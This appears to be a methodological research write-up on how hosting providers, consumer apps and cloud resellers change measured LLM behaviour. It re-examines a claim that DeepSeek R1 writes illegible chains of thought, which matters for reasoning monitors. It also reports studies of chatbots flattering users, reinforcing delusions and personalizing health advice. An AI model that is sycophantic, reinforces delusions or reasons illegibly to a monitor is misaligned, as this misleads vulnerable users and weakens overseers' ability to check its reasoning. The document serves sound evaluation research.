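The researcher would probably dismiss the loss as noise if she had 100 answers, but with 10,000 she would be confident that the instruction had harmed the model.

The scores in this example are invented, but the shares come from real logs of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on GPQA, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist collected through OpenRouter. With the same configuration, the split between the hosts Nebius and DeepInfra was 90 to 10 in one run and 15 to 85 in another.

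Researchers still use default routing. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) compared nine models as judges and reached eight of them through OpenRouter, at temperature zero but without fixing the host. The paper acknowledges that this limits reproducibility. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* also used OpenRouter, for two of its models, but kept each run on one host and split each model's runs evenly between two hosts. Its pooled results still mix hosts, but in known proportions, and the paper also gives the results for each host.

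### What Exacto selects for

OpenRouter introduced a routing option called Exacto to try to reduce the differences between hosts. The first version, which Clark announced in October 2025, covered five models and used a hand-picked list of hosts. The list included only hosts that were among the best for accurate tool calls, where the model called tools about as often as it did on other hosts, and that customers did not frequently block. Clark warned that the list was not a judgement of a host's overall quality.

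In March 2026, OpenRouter automated the selection of hosts for requests with tools. The system, described in *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), compares each host's speed, tool calls and benchmark scores with those of other hosts of the same model. It checks whether each tool call is valid JSON, names a tool from the request and fits that tool's declared format. The benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond and an airline customer-service test. The system recalculates the results about every five minutes and moves hosts with unusually poor results to the back of the queue.

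Oliva reports that the share of faulty tool calls fell from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek V3.2's score on the airline test rose from 69% to 74%. These figures compare traffic before and after a change OpenRouter made only two days before the post. Customers may have sent different requests in the two periods, which could explain some of the fall in errors, but probably not a fall as large as GLM-5's.

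Customers can now request the same ranking for any model by adding ":exacto" to its name. According to OpenRouter's *Exacto variant*, the suffix doesn't use a separate set of endpoints. Weaker hosts move down the list but remain available, so an answer can still come from one of them if the better hosts fail. Because the ranking keeps changing, two runs with Exacto may use different hosts.

Comparing a host with the others is also unreliable when most of them run the same engine with the same bug. The faulty behaviour becomes the norm, so the comparison gives no reason to demote any of them, and a host that had fixed the bug might look like the exception.

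Exacto also doesn't test most of what a safety researcher would want to hold constant. A host can produce correctly formatted tool calls while the model refuses fewer harmful requests or calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. Oliva attributes most of the differences between hosts to tool-call parsers and has seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool-call quality, but quantization could still have changed the model's refusals or reasoning length. OpenRouter has occasionally seen a host use 30% more tokens than the median on the same benchmark tasks. It reports such cases to the host, but as of March 2026 its router did not take them into account.

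## How a finding about DeepSeek R1's reasoning changed with the provider

Differences between hosts have undermined one published finding in AI safety. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 often writes gibberish while it reasons. In April 2026, nostalgebraist ran the same code through a different host and got readable reasoning throughout (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*).

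### Why readable reasoning matters

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer. Safety researchers hope to monitor this text for signs that the model intends to do something harmful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two things that such monitoring needs. Legibility is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output.

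Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, it doesn't encourage the model to keep its reasoning readable. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a post that also describes a second rerun of Jose's experiment, notes that Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, both found unreadable reasoning in OpenAI's models. One example is "parted disclaim marinade". OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, so outside researchers look for the same behaviour in open-weight models.

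### Fourteen models and a scale of illegibility

Jose tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond questions without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. R1-Zero is an earlier version of R1 that DeepSeek built from V3 before training for readability.

GPT-4o graded the reasoning for legibility, giving higher scores to less legible text. The excerpts below come from R1's reasoning about one chemistry question, which asks how many products a reaction can have.

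| Score | Excerpt |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed" |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" |
| 7 | "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" |
| 8 | "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" |

Jose considered text with a score above 5 difficult to monitor. R1 averaged 4.30, but 29.4% of its chains of thought scored 7 or higher. R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and QwQ averaged 3.78. The Claude models were the only reasoning models that never became illegible.

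The gibberish usually appeared late in the reasoning, and more often on harder questions, even after adjusting for length. The models returned to clear language for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote gibberish, so Jose thought reinforcement learning had probably caused it in R1 and R1-Zero.

### Cutting off the illegible part

Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped QwQ answer. He cut off its reasoning where the score first reached 6, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer immediately. According to the paper's abstract, this lowered accuracy by 53%. His blog post describes the effect as a 36% increase in incorrect answers.

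The cut removed any sensible reasoning that came after the nonsense words as well as the words themselves, so the drop doesn't show that the words were useful. A commenter on Jose's post gave the example of a model that adds 43, 29, 86 and 12 and writes meaningless words between the steps. Cutting the text at the first meaningless word leaves only 43 + 29 = 72 and removes the other two additions. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000, to avoid discarding legible text in the same chunk as the gibberish, and got similar results. This version still removed everything after the cut.

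In another test, Jose collected 100 of QwQ's answers to each question and compared the legible ones with the illegible ones. The average correlation between illegibility and correctness was 0.061. He concluded that the model made some use of the illegible text but had not found a better way to reason than ordinary language.

### A faulty deployment or a quantized one

*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* quotes a comment that the blogger nostalgebraist made before the rerun, arguing that the R1 examples looked like the output of a badly configured server. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's reasoning was usually fluent even on long, hard problems, but some hosts on OpenRouter intermittently produced "token soup", text that looks almost as if the server were picking tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. Nostalgebraist predicted that the problem would vary between hosts and be largely absent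 from DeepSeek's own API.

Jose replied that he had seen legible reasoning from some hosts, but he remembered those hosts being marked as serving a quantized R1. When he excluded them, the reasoning was fairly consistently illegible. Both bloggers had therefore seen results differ between hosts, but they disagreed about which hosts were running the model properly.

The files from the experiment don't match Jose's recollection. His settings allowed two hosts, Nebius and an endpoint labelled "targon/fp8", and nostalgebraist found that every request in the main R1 run had gone to Targon. The illegible text in the paper therefore seems to have come from an endpoint labelled as quantized.

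### The same code on Novita

By April 2026, Targon no longer offered R1 on OpenRouter, leaving only Novita and Azure. At first, nostalgebraist used both, but Azure often returned an empty final answer, apparently because the model reached its token limit while still reasoning. nostalgebraist then repeated the experiment with Novita alone. As in the original experiment, R1 answered the first 100 GPQA Diamond questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning.

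| | Novita, rerun | Targon, recalculated | Targon, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 2.28 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.76 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| Score of 3 or more | 33% | 79.3% | 70% |
| Score of 7 or more | 0% | 20.3% | 29.4% |
| Correct | 40.5% | 36.6% | – |
| Partially correct | 30.8% | 23.1% | – |
| Incorrect | 28.8% | 40.3% | – |

Novita's chains of thought had a mean score of about 2.30. None scored above 5, and only three scored 5. GPT-4o criticized those three for repetition, unclear phrasing and difficult chemical notation. nostalgebraist could not reproduce the paper's percentages from its data and got 20.3% instead of 29.4%, but both figures are far above Novita's 0%.

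Chance can't explain the difference in the means. Even if the three answers to each question were so alike that they counted as one, each mean would rest on 100 observations, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(2.135² / 100 + 0.755² / 100) ≈ 0.23

The observed difference of 2.03 is almost nine times as large.

A change in the grader could have had the same effect, since OpenAI might have updated GPT-4o between October 2025 and April 2026. In the second rerun, published a few days after the first, GPT-4o graded the original R1 reasoning again and gave largely consistent scores, which mostly rules this out. New reasoning from R1 was again much more legible, and the worst example scored 5. This rerun also used Novita, so it confirms the result only for that host.

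### Which host ran the model properly

A faulty server could in principle make reasoning more readable, so legibility alone doesn't show which host was faulty. nostalgebraist therefore compared the hosts' accuracy. A deployment mistake is much more likely to make a model worse at chemistry and physics than better, so the host with more correct answers is probably running R1 more faithfully.

Novita's R1 gave fully correct answers 3.9 points more often, but with about 300 answers from each host, that lead is about one standard error and could be chance. Its rate of incorrect answers was 11.5 points lower, which is about three standard errors and much less likely to be chance.

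nostalgebraist also looked at the questions on which Targon's three answers had an average illegibility of 7 or more. Targon's answers to these were incorrect 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's. This comparison probably exaggerates Novita's advantage. The questions were the ones on which Targon's run had gone badly, and some of them might have gone better in a second run on Targon too. The overall scores don't have this bias.

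The accuracy argument depends on both hosts having run the same checkpoint. A host could give better answers by running a later release, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, under the older name. Neither rerun produced evidence that Novita did this, and nostalgebraist considers it implausible that Novita secretly ran a better model. More likely, something was wrong with R1 on Targon.

### Jose's concession

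Jose commented that the rerun was "pretty convincing" evidence that bad inference setups had contaminated his results. He accepted that his paper did not properly support some of its claims, and wrote that he should have compared the hosts' performance on capability tests instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He had also heard from others that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

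Jose disagreed with one inference, that R1's lower accuracy on Targon was evidence that the gibberish was not helping the model. He answered nostalgebraist that illegible reasoning could be worse than legible reasoning and still be better than none. In that case, a monitor would miss reasoning that the model was using. nostalgebraist agreed, and clarified that the claim was only that R1 could have done better with legible reasoning. The rerun did not test whether R1 on Targon would have done worse if it had stopped reasoning when the gibberish began.

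The concession affects the paper's claims unequally, because both the rerun and the evidence for a faulty host concern only R1.

| Claim | Evidence after the reruns |
|---|---|
| R1 often reasons illegibly | Lost its support: both reruns on Novita found legible reasoning |
| R1-Zero often reasons illegibly | Not retested |
| QwQ often reasons illegibly | The second rerun found similar scores, but they partly reflect other behaviour |
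| Claude's reasoning is more legible | Not retested, and the contrast with R1 no longer supports it |
| Cutting off QwQ's illegible reasoning lowers accuracy | Not retested |
| Reinforcement learning makes reasoning illegible | Weaker, because the contrast between V3 and R1 assumed that hosts ran both properly |

R1-Zero can't easily be retested because no API offers it any more. DeepSeek separately reported that the model had "poor readability and language mixing", as quoted in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026). But mixing English and Chinese is a milder problem than producing random words, since a monitor that can process both languages can still follow the reasoning.

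*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reran QwQ and found illegibility scores as high as in the original experiment or higher. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and GPT-4o-mini judged almost all of a random sample of its non-English passages to be coherent in context. Yet reasoning was much more likely to get a high illegibility score if it had at least 100 Chinese characters, or if the model often wrote "wait" or "hmm" and changed its mind. Different grader models also disagreed about the same text. QwQ's high scores are therefore repeatable, but they don't show how often a monitor would be unable to follow its reasoning.

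Jose suspected that the QwQ results depended less on the host, but he was not confident. The cut-off test used QwQ, so a fault in Targon's R1 doesn't directly affect it, but the test still has its original weakness because the cut removes sensible text along with nonsense. In a comment on Jose's post, the person who did the second rerun described a related test that gave QwQ complete chains of thought and had it write only the answer. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but this effect disappeared after an adjustment for length.

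Apollo Research and METR found illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models, so the concern about it doesn't depend on R1. But R1 had become a standard example. In January 2026, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* cited the strange language of R1 and OpenAI's o3 as a reason to study how training affects legibility.

### The unknown fault

Nobody has established what was wrong with R1 on Targon. Both hosts apparently used FP8, but they may have quantized the model differently. The engine, chat template, sampling settings or attention cache could also be responsible. The two runs were about six months apart, so the hosts' software may have changed as well. The measured differences in jailbreak success between engines are also unexplained.

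Sampling shows how a small fault could produce something like token soup. Suppose that the best token's logit is 15 higher than the logits of 100,000 unsuitable tokens. At temperature T, the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of

100,000 × exp(−15 / T) / (1 + 100,000 × exp(−15 / T))

At a temperature of 1, unlikely tokens have a combined probability of about 3%. A top-p of 0.95 would exclude them all, but a host that ignored that setting would produce one about every 33 tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, they would make up 82% of the text. Jose remembered that low temperatures reduced the gibberish.

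A constant error rate of this kind doesn't fit all of Jose's observations, though. At 3%, a 300-token final answer would contain about nine random tokens, but he found that the final answers were always legible and that the beginning of the reasoning was usually clear. A fault whose effect builds up over a long text would fit better, since each strange token makes the following ones harder to predict. R1's training may also have contributed, by making its reasoning more likely to become illegible when a server introduces small errors. The reruns can't rule this out, because they show only that R1 reasons legibly on Novita.

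Comparing both hosts with a reference deployment would be the natural check, but nostalgebraist notes that DeepSeek's API no longer offers R1, so the prediction about DeepSeek's own service remains untested. No test with self-hosted weights is reported for either rerun, though researchers could still run one because anyone can download R1. They could then change the precision, engine or sampling settings one at a time to see whether the gibberish returns. Without Targon's exact configuration, they might find a fault that produces the same symptoms but couldn't be sure it caused the paper's results.

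*Lie to Me* (2026) tests whether models that follow a hint planted in a question acknowledge the hint in their reasoning. R1 did so in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. The paper gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, its judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the R1 that OpenRouter served may have changed since the earlier study. Because the hints and the judge's definition also differed, the two percentages can't show how much of the difference, if any, came from the model's deployment.

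## Consumer apps compared with the API

Using a model through its own developer avoids the differences between third-party hosts. But developers usually run at least two serving stacks, one for the consumer app (including its website) and one for the API, and a model with the same name can give different answers on each.

Most research uses the API because a program can easily send it thousands of requests. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In 96% of the studies, researchers tested models mainly through APIs, although the public mostly uses the apps.

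### What an app adds to a message

An app adds its developer's system prompt, while an API request usually has none unless the researcher writes one. Klem and Peters suspect the apps' prompts increase sycophancy, because developers often write them to make the chatbot warm and supportive, and other research has found that warmer answers can be more sycophantic.

The app may also add the user's saved preferences, facts from earlier conversations and the current conversation so far. Two people who type the same question can therefore give the model different prompts. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawsuit over this kind of personalization. It alleges that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care when he had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

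Apps often determine automatically when to use tools. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) could not turn off web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to search. Text boxes can also change the input. One app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the team's software had to enter the text another way.

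Some apps also choose which model answers. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no indication that this happens to GPT-4o requests made through the API. ChatGPT also has a health service, with its own model training, that switches on when it detects a question about the user's health. Pu and colleagues selected it for 50 questions, but it activated for only 42, because the other eight were about somebody else's health.

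### Seven systems side by side

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the app and API versions of seven systems on standard benchmarks, sending identical prompts to both. The systems were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes.

Six of the nine benchmarks test general abilities, and the team used 858 of their most informative questions. BBQ, which covers social stereotypes, and AA-Omniscience, which covers specialist facts, have 200 questions each. The ninth measures sycophancy with 100 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each pair tells the same story from opposite sides, so a model that tells both posters they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever asks.

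Every system answered each question five times in the app and five times through the API. The software waited until a session for each system was ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so an update between the two measurements is unlikely to explain a difference. The team also turned off memory, chat history and, where possible, tools.

The API scored 3.4 points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 5.6). The table shows the average scores of the seven systems. For the sycophancy test, the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model did not side with both posters.

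| Benchmark | API | App | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 |
| WinoGrande (completing ambiguous sentences) | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 |
| AA-Omniscience | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 |
| BBQ | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 |
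| ARC (school science) | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 |

The sycophancy test accounts for more than a third of the average difference. Without it, the average falls to a little over 2 points. The largest single gap, 28.4 points, was on this test. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both posters in 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% in the app.

The API scored higher in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark and lower in 7. Three of the seven exceptions involved GPT-5.3 Instant, which did slightly better in the app on BBQ, HellaSwag and the sycophancy test.

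GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% on WinoGrande through the API but 75% in the app. The gap had a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five runs. Random variation in individual answers to the 133 questions would produce a much smaller spread, so something probably went wrong in only some runs. The app may have used a different model or setting in those runs, but the cause is unknown.

The seven systems also ranked differently in the apps than through the API. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was only 0.07 on GSM8K, but all seven API scores were between 97.9% and 99.1%, a range of about three questions, so chance could easily change the order. On AA-Omniscience, where the API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. The average therefore partly reflects how easy some of the benchmarks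 are.

### Imitating the app through the API

If the system prompt caused the gap, a researcher could copy it into her API requests instead of using the app. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using publicly circulating prompts that may be incomplete or out of date, and the gap did not close. They report that its average size, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. But the 45 individual gaps they list average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

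But the average hides large effects in opposite directions. The table shows how often each system sided with both posters in the sycophancy test.

| System | API | API with circulated prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 43.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 44.1% | 33.2% |

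The system prompt brought GPT-5.4's sycophancy on the API close to its app's level and pushed Gemini's well past its app's. It made Opus less sycophantic, although the Opus app is more sycophantic than the API. On HellaSwag, the circulated prompt lowered GPT-5.3's score from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the app scored 91.3%. System prompts can have large effects, but these ones don't reproduce the apps' behavior. Either they differ from the prompts the developers use, or other parts of the apps also matter.

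The prompts did reproduce most of the apps' inconsistency. Two answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 97.2% of the time through the API, 95.4% with the prompts and 94.8% in the apps.

Changing the temperature or top-p did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning did so in only one of eight tests. However, the team varied these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were small, so the settings could still contribute to the larger gaps on other benchmarks.

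### How far the comparison goes

Wang and colleagues matched each app to an API model by its name and the developer's documentation, so they can't be sure that both used the same checkpoint. Part of the gap may therefore come from different weights. This makes it harder to tell what the app's software does to a given model, but it matters little for judging how well an API score predicts an app's performance.

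The experiment also turned off memory, a feature that affects many real users. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which, because of personalization, identical prompts got different answers through bare API calls than in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. The gap for ordinary users could be larger or smaller than 3.4 points.

The paper also contradicts itself about whether the team asked the app multiple BBQ questions in the same conversation. Sharing a conversation probably made little difference. When the team repeated the test with a new conversation for every question, the scores of the two systems it checked changed by less than one point.

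A more doubtful claim is that moving from the API to the app can reduce performance as much as going back a full model version. The claim compares GPT-5.4 Thinking's average gap between the API and the app, 5.0 points, with an average difference of 4.5 points between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant. The first figure averages signed differences and the second averages absolute differences. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison, because GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher through the API on all nine benchmarks, so its signed and absolute averages are the same size. But GPT-5.4 Instant scored an average of 1.3 points lower than GPT-5.3 Instant, so going back a version would have raised the average score. The comparison also depends on WinoGrande. Without it, the gap between the API and the app is 3.3 points and the absolute difference between versions is about 4.0.

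### Sycophancy and a reversal in DeepSeek

Klem and Peters tested sycophancy on a larger sample and included a Chinese open-weight model. They compared the apps and APIs of ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and collected 57,000 answers. They used 1,000 pairs of posts and another 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. For these, GPT-4o graded whether the model validated the writer's feelings or behaviour, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's description of the situation.

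The apps were generally more sycophantic. The largest odds ratio was 7.56. At that ratio, a behaviour found in 50% of API answers would appear in about 88% of app answers.

DeepSeek was an exception on the paired posts. It sided with both posters in 43% of pairs in the app and 82.3% through the API, although Klem and Peters had turned off reasoning in both. A researcher who tested only the API would have greatly overestimated this kind of sycophancy in the app. No single correction would therefore convert API results into app results.

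The test compared two of DeepSeek's own services, so it doesn't show which one behaves more like the released weights. A researcher could find out by running the same posts through V4 Flash on her own hardware.

### Conversations about delusions

A chatbot's behaviour can also change over a long conversation. Kirgis and colleagues studied how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user open to strange theories, and research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand. One conversation began with a user who had slept for two hours and believed that lifts were stopping at the floors he thought of.

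The team sent each of 14 opening messages to both models through both the app and the API, which made 56 conversations with 20 chatbot replies each. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, so a reply with several instances could score more than 3. The table shows the average scores per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
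|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. The difference in harmful behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 14 conversations in each group. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but its differences are small enough to be due to chance.

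GPT-5 was less harmful than GPT-4o on both surfaces, but the improvement looked larger through the API, where harmful behaviour fell by 85%, compared with 69% in the app. GPT-4o initially reinforced delusions less in the app than through the API, but reached the same level in the app after about 15 replies. A test with only a few replies would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the app and the API.

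OpenAI's documentation described the GPT-5 API model as the one used in ChatGPT at the time, so there is better evidence here than in most comparisons that the app and the API used the same checkpoint. However, the team sent its API requests through OpenRouter, which could have introduced other differences. The two assistants' grades also agreed only moderately, although the main results were the same with either assistant or GPT-5 as the grader.

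### Products that change under the same name

Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from October 2025 with August results from the benchmark SpiralBench, which used the same opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in testing procedure is an unlikely explanation. Both tests used the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, but OpenAI can replace the model behind a "latest" name.

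ChatGPT had changed in a similar way that April, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and many users complained that it flattered them excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week but kept using the name, so anyone who studied "GPT-4o" in the app that week would have measured the withdrawn version.

An app can also change while the API stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web version mostly scored zero. GPT-4.1 also scored lower on the web than through the API, by 22 points, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points higher. These results come from a single prompt, so they are weak evidence about the models in general, but they show that web and API scores can differ in either direction.

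### The same health question in different apps

Pu and colleagues put 50 questions from real patients to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, asking each question three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API. They used new conversations without memory, left the API's system prompt empty and matched the other settings as closely as they could.

| Feature of the answers | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, app | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, app |
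|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Contain an emoji | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for information or offer more help | 70.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 67.3% |
| Contain "I can't" or "I cannot" about the model's own role | 10.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 24.7% |

Several differences between the app and the API reversed from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. For example, the app was more likely than the API to continue the conversation by asking for information or offering more help with GPT-5.3, but less likely with GPT-5.4. A researcher who applied a correction based on GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 would therefore have made her estimates worse.

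The measured length of an answer depends on what is counted as part of it. In the app, GPT-5.4 first displayed a short introduction about how it would approach the question. Without this introduction, the app's answers averaged 380 words, fewer than the API's.

The medical content varied much less. Pu and colleagues measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of medical concepts they shared by the number of distinct concepts across the two. With GPT-5.3, the average overlap was 65% between repeated answers from the same surface and 62% between an app answer and an API answer. They found no significant difference in the overlap of the levels of care that answers mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency department.

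The sources varied more. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, two app answers, or two API answers, shared about 17% of their cited pages, while an app answer and an API answer shared 11%. An API test may therefore give a reasonable idea of which conditions and treatments ChatGPT mentions, but a poor idea of which pages it sends patients to. The study did not assess whether the advice was correct.

### Moderation on the web and through the API

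Apps might also be stricter about sensitive subjects. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements on subjects such as religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and violence to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025. They collected one web answer and one API answer to each statement from each model. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, classified 18% of each model's web answers as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of GPT-5's.

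With only 100 statements, the 5-point difference for ChatGPT is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Gemini's 9-point difference is nearly two standard errors. The difference was much clearer with a separate classifier, which labelled 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. But it labelled 70% of all answers this way, so its standard was evidently much broader than GPT-4o's.

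The judges often disagreed about what counts as moderation. Claude Haiku, a second AI judge, matched the human annotators on only 14% of the ChatGPT comparisons. The researchers also put their instruction to "respond to this statement" in the system prompt on the API but in the user's message on the web. Models can treat these positions differently, so some of the difference between the API and the web may come from where the instruction was placed. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and the moderation rates don't show whether a content filter or the model produced the stricter answers.

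### Choosing an access surface

The table matches common research claims with access surfaces.

| Claim | Suitable access surface |
|---|---|
| What people receive from a chatbot app | The app, with the subscription, tools and memory that those people use |
| What a company's customers receive from a product built on an API | That product or, failing that, the API with the product's own prompts and tools |
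| How a prompt or setting affects a closed model | The developer's API, with everything else kept the same |
| What an open-weight model learned in training | A reference deployment, preferably on the researcher's own hardware |
| Whether an app changed after an update | The same app and account settings before and after the update |

The API is usually a better source of evidence than the app for claims about a closed model's weights, because it puts less between the researcher and the model and gives the researcher more control. API results are still indirect evidence, since the developer runs the serving stack.

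Testing apps is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services. Each system had to answer about 7,290 questions in the app, which takes about six days at that rate. Lipphardt and colleagues could not automate the apps and copied every prompt by hand. Developers' terms of service may also forbid automated use.

A researcher can reduce the work by running the full experiment through the API and repeating a random sample of it in the app. The sample should include every condition she wants to compare, because a difference between two models or prompts may appear in both the app and the API even when the rates themselves differ. The API alone would have shown that GPT-5 was less harmful than GPT-4o in the conversations about delusions, but it would not have shown how often either model reinforced a ChatGPT user's beliefs.

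## Closed models through cloud resellers, and added content filters

Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use closed models through those companies' clouds instead of the developer's API. The model usually keeps its name, but the cloud company may run a different serving stack, omit some of the API's features or add a content filter. Filters are a particular problem for safety research, because a script can easily count a blocked prompt as a refusal by the model.

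### Who runs Claude

All three clouds sell Anthropic's Claude, and each offers it in more than one version. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs one version itself as part of its Bedrock service. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's staff have no access to those servers. Anthropic runs the other version, Claude Platform on AWS. AWS says it gets new features on the same day as Anthropic's API, while Bedrock gets them after AWS integrates them. Google Cloud sells one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

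Anthropic runs both versions offered through Microsoft's cloud, one on Azure servers and one on its own. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* notes that each model has a single entry in the catalogue, and that the default is Azure if the model is available both ways. Two researchers who pick the same entry can therefore end up on different servers.

The table compares the routes for Claude Haiku 4.5. The details for Google's version come from Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

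| Route | Who runs the stack | Model name in the request | Missing features include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | – |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | global.anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0 | Web search, web fetch, code execution, batches |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 | Web fetch, code execution, batches |
| Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | claude-haiku-4-5, or any name the customer chooses | Batches |
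| Microsoft Foundry, Azure's servers | Anthropic | The same | Batches, code execution, newer versions of web search |

These gaps can change the results of experiments that use tools. Bedrock lacks Anthropic's web search, so a researcher there has to supply her own search tool, and the model reads different search results. If she requests code execution on an Azure-hosted deployment, she gets an error, so she knows it is missing. But Claude Code detects such deployments and adjusts its features automatically, so two runs of the agent could have different tools without any error.

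Access to new features also varies by platform. Anthropic notes that Bedrock doesn't accept the request header that turns on Claude's beta features, although AWS supports some of them through a field in the request body.

### One model, two scores

Server-side features can also change a benchmark score. Suppose a researcher tests a model on the same long tasks with two harnesses, the programs that present tasks to the model and carry out its actions. The model scores 60% with a harness that treats every developer's model alike, and 90% with one that uses the developer's own features for managing context during a task.

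The 60% figure is fairer for comparing models from different developers, while the 90% figure better indicates what a customer could achieve with the developer's features switched on. A researcher who uses the model through a service that lacks those features shouldn't expect to reach 90%. The two harnesses may also differ in other ways, in which case context management accounts for only part of the 30-point gap.

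### Fixed weights on a changing service

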